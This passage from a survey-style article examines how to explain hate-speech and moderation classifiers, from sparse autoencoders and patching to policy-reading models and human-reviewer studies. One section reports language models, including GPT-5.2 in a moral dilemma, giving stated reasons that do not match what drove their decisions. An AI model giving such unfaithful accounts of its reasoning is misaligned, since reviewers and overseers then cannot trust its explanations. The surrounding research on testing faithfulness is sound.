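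Patching can also mislead when it changes a single direction within a vector instead of a component's whole output. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a known counterexample, which can be reproduced with a vector of two numbers, $(c, d)$. The first number, $c$, is 1 for posts that mention a group and 0 for others, while $d$ is always 0. The score equals $d$, so the group has no influence on it. If a post with the vector $(0,0)$ is patched along the diagonal direction between $c$ and $d$, using the value from a post with the vector $(1,0)$, the result is $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and the score rises from 0 to 0.5. Information about the group now reaches the score through a path that the model never used. Replacing the whole vector would have given $(1,0)$ and left the score at 0.

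### Sparse autoencoders on a classifier

Sparse autoencoders are the most ambitious approach, because they try to find all the concepts in a model's vectors without anyone naming them first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expands a vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, sets all but a few of them to zero, and reconstructs the vector from the rest:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d$$

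Training minimises the difference between $\hat h$ and $h$. The entries of $z$ are called features. Because only a few can be active at once, researchers hope each will stand for one recognisable thing.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that uses these features to study a classifier's errors. Its example is a BERT model that sorts news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. The autoencoder rewrites each token's 768 numbers as 6,144 features, of which 8 are active. One feature responds to sports statistics, another to mentions of hostages, and another to two Nintendo consoles.

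SAEfarer ranks features because there are thousands of them, too many for a person to read through. For each feature, it finds all the articles with at least one token that activates the feature and counts how the model classified them. Users can then look up the features with the highest error rates, or those most closely tied to one kind of mistake, such as labeling technology articles as business. In a moderation classifier, the same ranking could list the features that are most common among false positives. A feature for gay identity might appear near the top, even if nobody had thought to look for one.

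Such a ranking needs a correction for chance. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 6% of texts and 1,000 of its features are active on only five texts each. About 30 of those features will have an error rate of 40% or more by chance. SAEfarer shows how often each feature is active, which helps users spot these cases. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this mistake to a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people, because the standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for them. They cite studies in which importance scores, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An engineer can check for this by repeating an analysis on an untrained copy of the classifier.

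Kerrigan and colleagues tested SAEfarer with five doctoral students who work on interpretability. After some training, each spent half an hour exploring the news classifier. The students gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100 and found the rankings helpful. But they often thought the model's errors on features with high error rates were reasonable, and they could not tell whether the model or the label was wrong. The tool showed only a few words around each activating token, so they asked to see whole articles. For toxic comments, even the whole text might not settle the question, since people who read the same comment disagree about the label.

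Most of the students also wanted to see all the features active on one text, which the tool did not offer. SAEfarer therefore currently explains classes of errors rather than individual ones. Some features had no clear meaning, and one student said the tool would be limited by the quality of its autoencoders. A feature's meaning can also change with how strongly it activates. One feature responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle but also responded weakly to "shuttled" in an unrelated article. Kerrigan and colleagues add that their rankings show only correlation. A feature for gay identity could be common among false positives even if the classifier were reacting to something else in those posts.

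### Do the features drive the decision?

Switching off a feature and scoring the text again tests for a causal effect, and it works on a single post. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to BERT and six other models on four datasets, including one of offensive tweets. Each method had to describe a model's decisions with 20 concepts. The table gives the averages for BERT. The first column of figures shows how often switching off a concept changed the prediction for texts that contained it. The second shows how similar those texts were in meaning, a proxy for how readable the concept is.

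| Method | Predictions changed | Similarity of the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 2.0% | 0.31 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 0.45 |
| HI-Concept | 29.7% | 0.18 |

ClassifSAE, Le Bail and colleagues' own version, trains the autoencoder together with a small classifier that imitates the model's decisions. HI-Concept is an earlier method whose training rewards concepts for changing the output. As expected, its concepts influenced the decisions most, but they were the least coherent of the three. With an ordinary autoencoder, switching off a concept changed so few predictions that an engineer who tried it on one wrongly flagged post would usually learn nothing about the error.

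The reconstruction adds another problem. When Le Bail and colleagues replaced BERT's vectors with the ordinary autoencoder's version of them, about 2.6% of the predictions changed before anyone had switched off a concept. An error could therefore disappear merely because the autoencoder copied the vector badly. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change to the original vector,

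$$h'=h+W_d(z'-z)$$

where $z'$ is the list of features after the edit. The part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct then stays in place.

An inactive feature is also hard to interpret, which matters for violations that the classifier misses. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that a more specialised feature, perhaps one for threats with weapons, can activate in place of a general one. BERT may therefore have recognised the threat in a post even if its general feature for threats is inactive.

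Simpler tools may do as well as sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 classification tasks, using either sparse autoencoder features or the original vectors of two language models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The features gave no consistent advantage, even with little training data, rare classes or wrong labels. They seemed promising at first for finding shortcuts and bad labels in a dataset, but ordinary methods found similar things. In a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues trace some of the disagreement in this field to weak comparisons. One apparent advantage of the features shrank once researchers let the baseline use all the tokens in a text instead of only the last one.

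Anthropic's interpretability team did influential early work on sparse autoencoders, but its aims have changed over the past year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a move away from breaking models down completely and towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, including finding the causes of particular unwanted behaviours. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as autoencoder features, which weakens the case for training an autoencoder.

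Features may be more useful for building a new classifier than for explaining an old one. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to detect machine-written text. They trained autoencoders on the fine-tuned model, had a language model describe each feature, and kept only the features whose descriptions predicted well when they would be active. A linear model on these features had an F1 score of 96.8, compared with 98.0 for the original detector. In the linear model, each feature contributes its weight times its activation to a decision, as in the old word filters, and has a written description.

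The rebuilt detector shared the weaknesses of the original. On one set of unfamiliar texts, both had an F1 score of about 75. On another, with the threshold set so that each wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, the original caught 75% of the machine-written texts and the rebuilt version 64%. Using features from the model before fine-tuning raised the F1 score on the first set to 92, which suggests that the detector had learned shortcuts during fine-tuning. A platform that switched to such a classifier could explain each decision exactly in terms of the classifier's features, but those explanations would not account for the errors of the model it replaced.

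## Moderation models that give reasons

The methods discussed so far all try to explain a classifier after it has been trained. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that this is too late. Ordinary training rewards a model only for correct predictions. It does not ensure that the model's internal variables have a meaning, or that its score for a text with missing words is informative. Post-hoc methods therefore look for a structure that training was not designed to create.

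The alternative is a model that supplies its own reasons. A platform can train a classifier on the words that people highlighted as evidence, or use a language model that reads the policy and writes a justification. It can also build the decision from parts that a person can inspect. A hard case for all of these is a post that quotes a slur in order to condemn it:

"A man on the bus called my son a ___ today. Nobody should have to hear that."

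Hate speech policies commonly allow some posts that spell out a racial slur, but a classifier that has learned to treat the slur as a sign of abuse will flag them.

### Training on human highlights

*HateXplain* describes how to turn human highlights into a target for BERT's attention. If $r_i$ is the share of annotators who highlighted token $i$, the target for that token is

$$a_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

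The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the target concentrates on highlighted tokens. In a seven-token post where everyone highlighted only the same token, that token's target is 0.31 at $\tau=1$ and 0.96 at $\tau=0.2$. Training then adds a penalty for the difference between these targets and the last layer's attention from CLS to each token.

The trained model was slightly more accurate, at 69.8% instead of 69.0%, and better at telling toxic posts about a group from normal posts about the same group. But its attention matched the human highlights less well than before, even though it had been trained to match them. The score fell from 0.778 to 0.626, where 1 is a perfect match. In an older kind of network with a single attention layer, the same training raised the score from 0.643 to 0.841. The drop may be partly because the researchers tuned the settings for classification and not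 for explanations. Tests of faithfulness gave mixed results, as they did for the attention penalty in the media-bias study.

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) reports that a RoBERTa model trained with highlights was more accurate than ordinary BERT and RoBERTa models, and that its SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores matched the highlights better. The closer match is evidence only of plausibility, and it can depend on the measure used. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.01 on HateXplain between two common measures of this match.

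Highlights are particularly unhelpful for the bus post. Annotators highlighted nothing in posts they considered normal, and the training target for such posts is equal attention to every token. The words "Nobody should have to hear that" make the post acceptable, but the target gives them no more weight than "on the bus". In hateful posts, the highlights often fall on slurs. The three most common content words in the highlights, two slurs and a word for Muslims, occur in 30% of hateful posts. Training on these highlights could easily strengthen the reliance on slurs that causes the error.

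### Models that read the policy

A policy-reading model receives the platform's policy and the post, and writes its reasoning before it gives a verdict. In October 2025, OpenAI released one called gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download and run. *AdaGuard* (2026) lists several others that accept a policy, including DynaGuard and Qwen3Guard. Developers can change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model. For the bus post, a developer could write, "Allow posts that quote a slur in order to report or condemn it." In March 2026, OpenAI also published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*.

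OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test that gave models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. Accuracy on each policy could be much higher than these scores. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%.

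OpenAI developed the approach with an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched human experts' judgments. When training gpt-oss-safeguard, it did not directly reward or penalize the reasoning text. This training therefore gave the model no incentive to make its reasoning look good, which is an advantage, but it also did nothing to ensure that the reasoning was accurate. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was asked to apply.

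*ConsisGuard* (2026) distinguishes two ways a written reason can fail. The reason may misapply the policy, for example with a claim that the policy bans every use of a slur. Or the verdict may not follow from the reason, as when a model writes that the post's author condemns the slur but flags the post anyway. A reader who has the policy can spot both faults without knowing how the model works internally, but can't diagnose a strange importance score that way.

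A reason can pass both checks and still be a false account of how the model reached its decision. The training method in *ConsisGuard* shows how a model might learn to produce such reasons. A teacher model receives the policy, the post and the correct verdict, and writes a rationale. A filter removes rationales that misapply the policy or fail to support the verdict, and the moderation model learns from the rest. Because the teacher received the verdict before writing, these rationales are justifications rather than records of how a decision was made.

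### Does the text describe the cause?

The reasoning text can influence the verdict, because a language model generates each word from all the words before it. But the post is also part of the input, so a slur in the post can affect the verdict directly, whether or not the reasoning mentions it.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) describes an early test in which five language models gave explanations that could be checked by querying the models again. In one version, a model listed the words it needed to classify a text. The researchers blanked out those words and gave the text back to the model in a new session. If it could still classify the text, the explanation was unfaithful. In another version, the model edited the text to reverse its own classification, and the researchers checked whether the classification changed.

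The results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. For film reviews, Llama 2 did best with edits, Mistral with word lists, and Falcon 40B when it blanked out the words itself. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy concluded that users should not generally trust such explanations. These models are now old, and the study discarded every text that a model had classified wrongly, so it did not test explanations of errors. It also could not test free-form reasons like those a moderation model writes.

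Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a way to test free-form reasons. A faithful explanation, they argue, should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. In one pair, for example, two heart patients might differ only in age. The procedure had four steps:

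1. The model under test decides the original case and explains its decision.
2. Five other language models see the decision and predict what the model will decide in the related case.
3. They predict again after reading the explanation.
4. The model under test decides the related case, which shows which predictions were right.

The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

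$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors, so NSG is 33%. Every model's explanations helped, with NSG ranging from 11% to 37%. Larger commercial models did not do clearly better than smaller ones, so one cannot assume that their successors' explanations eliminate the remaining errors.

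Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the related case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men when it could have swerved into four women. Its stated reasons were that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. A moderation model could similarly allow the bus post, giving the reason that its author condemns the slur, and then flag the same post about a different group.

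It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from models' self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had made the same decision. NSG fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The drop is evidence of some self-knowledge, but the unrelated models' explanations still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

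None of the seven datasets is about moderation. The closest is probably the set of moral dilemmas, where the explanations helped least, with an average NSG of 6%. In a preliminary analysis, explanations were also less informative when the models' reported confidence was lower, which suggests they may be least informative on borderline posts.

### Splitting the decision into questions

A platform can ask a model a few narrow questions and combine the answers with a fixed rule, instead of asking for a written explanation. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tests this approach on four hate speech datasets. It mainly tests decision models, which take a text and a question and choose from a list of answers. One is Jev, a commercial service from TypeSafe, and another is Laya, which runs on a recent encoder from the BERT family.

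The questions came from each dataset's own definition of hate speech. For HateCheck, a set of short texts written to test specific abilities, there were two:

- **Targeting:** is the target a protected group, or a person because they belong to one?
- **Abuse:** does the text, in its full context, convey abuse toward that target?

The text counts as hate only if both answers are yes. Another dataset needed a longer rule, with questions about intent, the target and the type of conduct. The table compares a single direct question with the split version. The F1 scores are averages over both classes. MHS is a collection of comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter.

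| Model | F1 on MHS, direct → split | F1 on HateCheck, direct → split | Typical time per text, direct → split | Cost per 1,000 texts, direct → split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.691 → 0.682 | 0.960 → 0.957 | 336 → 343 ms | $0.033 → $0.054 |
| Laya | 0.695 → 0.732 | 0.701 → 0.690 | 48 → 53 ms | run locally |
| Decider | 0.801 → 0.707 | 0.730 → 0.390 | 134 → 135 ms | run locally |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.691 → 0.627 | 0.974 → 0.950 | 844 → 885 ms | $0.120 → $0.129 |
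| GPT-6 Sol | 0.682 → 0.683 | 0.976 → 0.978 | 1,426 → 1,383 ms | $1.177 → $1.256 |

Across ten models and the three datasets other than HateCheck, splitting the decision significantly improved 6 of 30 results and worsened 11. Some of the gains may have little to do with better judgment, because requiring two yes answers makes a model flag less often, much as a higher threshold does. When Paschalides and colleagues tuned the threshold for the direct question in nine cases, the split version was significantly better in only one and worse in three.

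Split decisions are useful because they leave a record. If the system flags the bus post, both answers must have been yes, and a person can see that "abuse: yes" is wrong because the author rejects the slur. In a false negative, the record shows which answer blocked the flag. For example, wrong "no" answers cut the share of hateful texts that Decider caught on HateCheck from 76% to 17%.

However, not every error can be traced to one answer. In the bus post, "targeting: yes" is arguably wrong too, since the man on the bus targeted the boy and the author did not. Correcting either answer would reverse the verdict, so neither is the sole cause. The record also doesn't show which answers are wrong. Someone has to judge them, and the datasets contain no human labels for these questions. Paschalides and colleagues conclude that the answers may support a review but should not serve as verified reasons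 for sanctions.

Each answer is still the output of an opaque model. Laya is an encoder, so an engineer who wants to know why its answer to "abuse" was yes must again rely on importance scores, with all their problems, although the question to investigate is narrower.

### Language models built to be interpretable

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues try to make the parts inside the model readable. Their Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, has an extra layer just before its output. This layer represents the text through a library of some 33,000 concepts, which the researchers had extracted from millions of documents. The score of each possible output $y$ is then an exact sum:

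$$\ell_y=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts do not cover. The researchers also trained the model on texts with masked words, so a text with a missing word is a normal input for it.

They define faithfulness by two conditions. The first, agreement, requires an explanation to predict what happens when someone changes the input or a concept. If the explanation implies a change of $\hat\Delta\ell_y$ in the score and the real change is $\Delta\ell_y$, then

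$$|\Delta\ell_y-\hat\Delta\ell_y|\le\xi$$

for some chosen tolerance $\xi$. The other condition, validity, requires that training prepared the model for that kind of change. The earlier "idiot" and "stupid" example fails on agreement: SHAP gave "stupid" a score of zero, but deleting the word changed the output by 1. Masking most of a post fails on validity for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, which rarely saw mask tokens.

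This is more precise than asking whether an explanation reflects the model's "reasoning process", because one can test it. It also separates the accuracy of a concept's numerical contribution from the accuracy of its name. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. Its contribution would still predict the effect of switching it off, but a reader would misunderstand what the model had used. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues treat this as a failure of semantic faithfulness but not of causal faithfulness.

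Suppose someone adapted such a model to moderation, and it flagged the bus post with a score of 2.0. That score might be the sum of +2.1 for racial slurs, −0.3 for complaints about racism and +0.2 for the remainder. An engineer would see that the complaint had counted for too little, which importance scores for words can rarely show. But the sum is exact only for the model's last step, so it does not show why the earlier layers registered the complaint so weakly. The researchers do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

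The loss in performance seems moderate. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. However, it is a general language model, and the guarantees are weaker if the constraints are introduced only during fine-tuning, so a platform could not simply add them to its existing BERT classifier.

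### The case for keeping encoders

Cost is the most obvious argument for encoders. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page, while BERT-base has 0.11 billion. At the prices in the table, checking Roblox's 6.1 billion daily chat messages would cost about $7 million a day with GPT-6 Sol and $200,000 with Jev. Both figures are for verdicts without reasons, because Paschalides and colleagues had switched off written reasoning.

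An encoder also gives the same output for the same input until the platform retrains it, whereas language models often vary from run to run. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, Qwen3-32B's answers varied so much between runs that even a perfect predictor of its usual answers would have reached an NSG of only 78%. A hosted model's owner may also change it without renaming it, a problem that open models such as gpt-oss-safeguard avoid.

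The main argument against encoders is that they have no link to the written rule and can fail badly when the posts or the rule change. DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, reached F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.82 on the datasets it was trained on, but it scored 0.33 when Paschalides and colleagues trained it on HateXplain and tested it on HateCheck. Jev and GPT-6 Sol scored above 0.95 on HateCheck without task-specific training. HateCheck includes posts that quote hate speech to oppose it, but their paper reports no separate result for those posts.

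The newer models' verdicts, though, depend less on the written rule than they appear to. Supplying a dataset's definition of hate speech changed between 3% and 28% of the decision models' verdicts. In 28 comparisons, which also included a model trained to follow policies, the definition significantly improved agreement with the labels in 8 and worsened it in 8. Melis and colleagues had found similarly inconsistent effects with three older language models. Labels are an imperfect test of whether a model follows a definition, because a verdict can follow the definition and contradict the label. Even so, a platform that adds an exemption for quoted slurs cannot assume that the model will apply it.

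A platform can also use both. When Paschalides and colleagues passed the 20% of texts on which Laya was least certain to GPT-6 Sol, the F1 score on one dataset rose from 0.66 to 0.73. This would not help with the bus post if the encoder were confidently wrong about it.

Suppose a fine-tuned encoder flags that post. If an engineer removes the slur, the score drops sharply, but if they instead remove "Nobody should have to hear that", it stays the same. These edits show quite clearly that the classifier reacts to the slur and ignores the condemnation. They do not connect the decision to any rule, and fixing the error means collecting labelled examples and retraining.

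Suppose a policy-reading model flags the post and gives the reason that it contains a racial slur aimed at a child, which the policy forbids. Anyone with the policy can object that it exempts condemnation, and a developer can reword the exemption and try again within minutes. Finding out whether the slur caused the verdict requires the same test as for the encoder. If the model still flags the post with "genius" in place of the slur, the slur was not necessary for the verdict, even though the model gave it as the reason.

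## Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation of why a classifier flagged a post may be shown to a moderator who reviews its decisions, an engineer or auditor, or the user who wrote the post. A person's trust in a model is warranted if they rely on it where it is right and overrule it where it is wrong. Explanations can have other effects that look similar to warranted trust, such as making people feel more confident, work faster or find a decision fairer, even if they miss every mistake.

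Suppose a classifier gets a share $a$ of its decisions right, and a reviewer follows a share $f$ of the right ones and overrules a share $o$ of the wrong ones. With two classes, their joint accuracy is

$$A=a f+(1-a)\,o$$

An explanation can make a reviewer catch fewer of a model's mistakes without lowering the reviewer's overall accuracy. If a model is right 84% of the time, a reviewer who follows 95% of its correct decisions and overrules 60% of its mistakes is right about 89% of the time. If an explanation makes the reviewer agree with the model more often, following 97% of its correct decisions and overruling 50% of its mistakes, the reviewer's accuracy is still about 89%, but the reviewer catches a sixth fewer mistakes.

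### Agreement with the model

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a flaw in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In one of them, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the help of a model that came with explanations, but the model alone reached 87%. People had improved by deferring to a more accurate model, and the results would have been better still if the model had worked alone.

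Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged beer or book reviews, or answered questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, a fine-tuned RoBERTa made the predictions and LIME highlighted the words that influenced them. On beer reviews, the model was 84% accurate and unaided people 82%, while people who saw the model's prediction and confidence reached 89%. Adding highlights did not change this significantly (88%). Highlights chosen by a person were not significantly better than LIME's.

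The averages combined opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the model's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong. On book reviews, it raised their accuracy on the model's mistakes by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these mistakes were easy to see, so participants may have learned to distrust the model. Explanations may therefore help least with the errors people would miss without them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a more recent study of reasoning tasks, people's accuracy on questions the AI got wrong was 34% both before and after they read its explanation.

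### Highlighted words in toxic comments

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested highlights on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They deliberately chose many comments that their model got wrong, so that people could not do well just by agreeing with it. The model was a recurrent network, an older design than BERT, and was right on 38% of the comments. For each comment, 480 participants had to predict what share of other raters had called it toxic, choosing from four ranges. These are the averages for the four main groups:

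| What people saw | Accuracy | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments flagged | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54% | 28% | 18% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51% | 35% | 13% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 53% | 32% | 16% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52% | 34% | 14% | 10.0 |

Highlights did not significantly change accuracy. When people saw no prediction, highlights led them to miss more toxic comments and flag fewer harmless ones, perhaps because they paid less attention to the text that wasn't highlighted. When people saw a prediction, these differences were too small to be reliable, but highlights saved them nearly two seconds per comment.

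Carton and colleagues also gave one group highlights from a simple list of toxic words instead of from the model making the predictions. These worked about as well as the model's own highlights, so any benefit from highlights in this experiment did not depend on their being faithful to the model.

In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed 283 people 12 tweets that a fine-tuned RoBERTa had flagged as anti-Asian hate, half of them wrongly. People who saw LIME highlights reported about half as much added discomfort as people who saw no explanation, but Nguyen and colleagues report no significant gain in accuracy. A third group saw counterfactual edits, which are slightly altered versions of the tweets that the model would have passed. This group judged the tweets less accurately than the group with highlights, and its agreement with anti-Asian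 stereotypes rose more than that of the group without explanations. Some of the edited tweets were still insulting, and Nguyen and colleagues think the insults may have seemed acceptable because the model passed them.

### Written reasons

A written explanation can change people's minds about a post even when the explanation is wrong. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3, an early large language model, to write explanations of why a tweet was hateful, why it was not, or both. They recruited 2,400 people to rate 100 tweets from HateXplain from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). Harmless tweets had an average rating of 3.16 without an explanation and 3.64 with an explanation of why they were hateful. For hateful tweets, an explanation of why they were harmless lowered the average from 3.96 to 3.57. The averages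 hardly changed when people saw both explanations together.

Wang and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. This figure is less convincing than the averages because it comes from comparing the majority judgment of three raters with that of three others, and two such groups would sometimes disagree even if neither saw an explanation.

Correct explanations can help people judge posts that a classifier gets wrong. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) gave 454 crowd workers 30 posts, 20 of which a fine-tuned relative of BERT had misclassified. Some workers also saw short notes in which experts named the stereotype a post implied or explained why the post was harmless. The notes raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on toxic posts the classifier had missed and by 7.7 points on harmless posts it had wrongly flagged.

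However, experts who knew the right answers wrote these notes, and the notes explained the posts, not the classifier. Notes by GPT-3.5 raised accuracy on the missed toxic posts by only 2.4 points. One of these notes wrongly described a toxic post as harmless, and 40% of the workers who saw the model's notes judged that post correctly, compared with 55% of those who saw none. Notes of either kind added four to five seconds to a typical decision of about 11 seconds.

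Showing arguments for several answers may protect people better than a single reason. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network. The participants had to choose the law that each post broke. One group saw a single suggested law with a reason, and another saw arguments for and against several laws. Each participant in these two groups received good advice on one illegal post and bad advice on another:

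| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice when the advice was good | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right choice when the advice was bad | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the advice was good | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

If both differences in accuracy are real, the balanced version is better whenever the advice is wrong more than about 14% of the time. The difference with good advice was not statistically significant, so the true threshold may be lower. Bad advice did the most harm when it named a closely related law and the least when it named an irrelevant one. Unlike the balanced version, the interface with one suggestion highlighted the suggested law in advance, so some of the balanced version's benefit may come from leaving out the recommendation rather than from the arguments.

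### A slur quoted by its target

Suppose a woman writes, "My manager called me a ___ in front of everyone. I'm not staying quiet about it," where the blank is a slur against a group she belongs to. The platform's policy allows people to quote slurs used against them, but a fine-tuned classifier flags the post, giving it a 0.94 probability of being a violation. Without the slur, the probability drops to 0.06, so an explanation that highlights the slur accurately shows what the classifier relied on.

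A moderator with only a few seconds sees a slur highlighted in red, remembers that the policy bans slurs, and may uphold the flag. The highlight shows which word triggered the flag, but the moderator has to decide whether the whole post breaks the rule. The highlight leaves out the words "called me", which make the post acceptable, because the classifier didn't use them.

The same highlight would appear on a post that used the slur as an insult. Suppose the classifier flags 100 posts containing the slur, 80 of them abusive and 20 from people describing abuse, and the explanation highlights the slur in all of them. A flag has an 80% chance of being right whether or not the moderator sees the highlight, so seeing it should not make the moderator more confident.

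There is some evidence that accurate highlights can make errors look reasonable. In *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), an image classifier labelled a picture "lemon" when the correct label was "pot pie", and highlighting the lemon showed people what the model had focused on. For a group of ambiguous errors like this one, highlights raised the average rating of correctness from 2.83 to 3.04. The effect is small, and the researchers singled out these images only after seeing the ratings.

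Carton and colleagues found, by contrast, that highlights tended to make people somewhat less likely to agree when the model called a comment toxic, perhaps because they could see that the highlighted words were weak evidence. The instructions had warned them that the model was not entirely reliable, which a moderator's software may not do. Given the results of Wang and colleagues, a written reason such as "contains a racial slur aimed at a woman" is probably riskier than a highlight. Raters in *Explain the Flag* also noted that some written reasons exaggerated how toxic a text was.

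### Professional moderators

Crowd workers are imperfect substitutes for moderators, who know their platform's policy and apply it every day. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) studied 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts, a third with no explanation, a third with the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with tags on the relevant words. For "immigrants are parasites", the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and a protected group, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

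The moderators took an average of 18.1 seconds per post. Tags saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, while the general policy text saved no time. With tags, nine of the moderators became significantly faster, 13 did not change and three became slower. All three had started with the tagged posts, so they may have been slower because they were still getting used to the task. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the tags, 80% said they had looked at the policy text only when in doubt, and 12% said they had ignored it.

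The experiment included a case much like the quoted slur. Harmless posts made up 10% of each third, and the researchers gave them misleading tags. In one of these posts, the writer quotes the insult "Women like me are scum?" and answers "Shut up". The researchers removed the tag that correctly marked "Shut up" as a rejection of the insult, but left the tags on the insult itself. The moderators' accuracy on harmless posts did not change significantly. They made about 2,000 decisions on such posts in each setting, so a large effect would probably have been visible.

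This is the best evidence against the worry that highlights mislead moderators, though only some of the harmless posts quoted hate to reject it. Human annotators supplied the tags because the best available model was too inaccurate, and a real system would make more mistakes than the simulated one. The correct tags did not make moderators more accurate either.

Professional experience does not always stop people from accepting a machine's mistakes. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which teachers were more likely to accept wrongly harsh grading if they believed it came from AI rather than a person. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a study of people who screened ideas. Written explanations made them especially likely to follow advice to reject an idea, even when the advice was wrong.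 Rejecting an idea resembles removing a post, although neither study concerned moderation.

Calabrese and colleagues found that explanations made professional moderators faster, but only when the explanations were specific to the post. The gains in accuracy on difficult cases came from experiments with lay people, who had either correct notes from experts or arguments on several sides. Those experiments do not show whether trained moderators would gain as much.

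### Searching for an unknown shortcut

Engineers and auditors also use explanations to decide whether a model is fit for use at all. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some of the classifiers relied on a shortcut that the researchers had planted in the training images, and some participants knew which shortcuts to look for. The table gives the median ratings of the faulty models:

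| Explanation | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted parts of the image | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Sensitivity to named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Participants who did not know about the shortcuts became more hesitant when they saw explanations, but they did not reject the faulty models. When shown influential training images, they gave sound models the same median rating, 3, as faulty ones, so their hesitation was not a reliable sign of a fault. The only people who rejected the faulty models were those who knew what to look for and saw the concept scores, which exist only for concepts that someone has already named.

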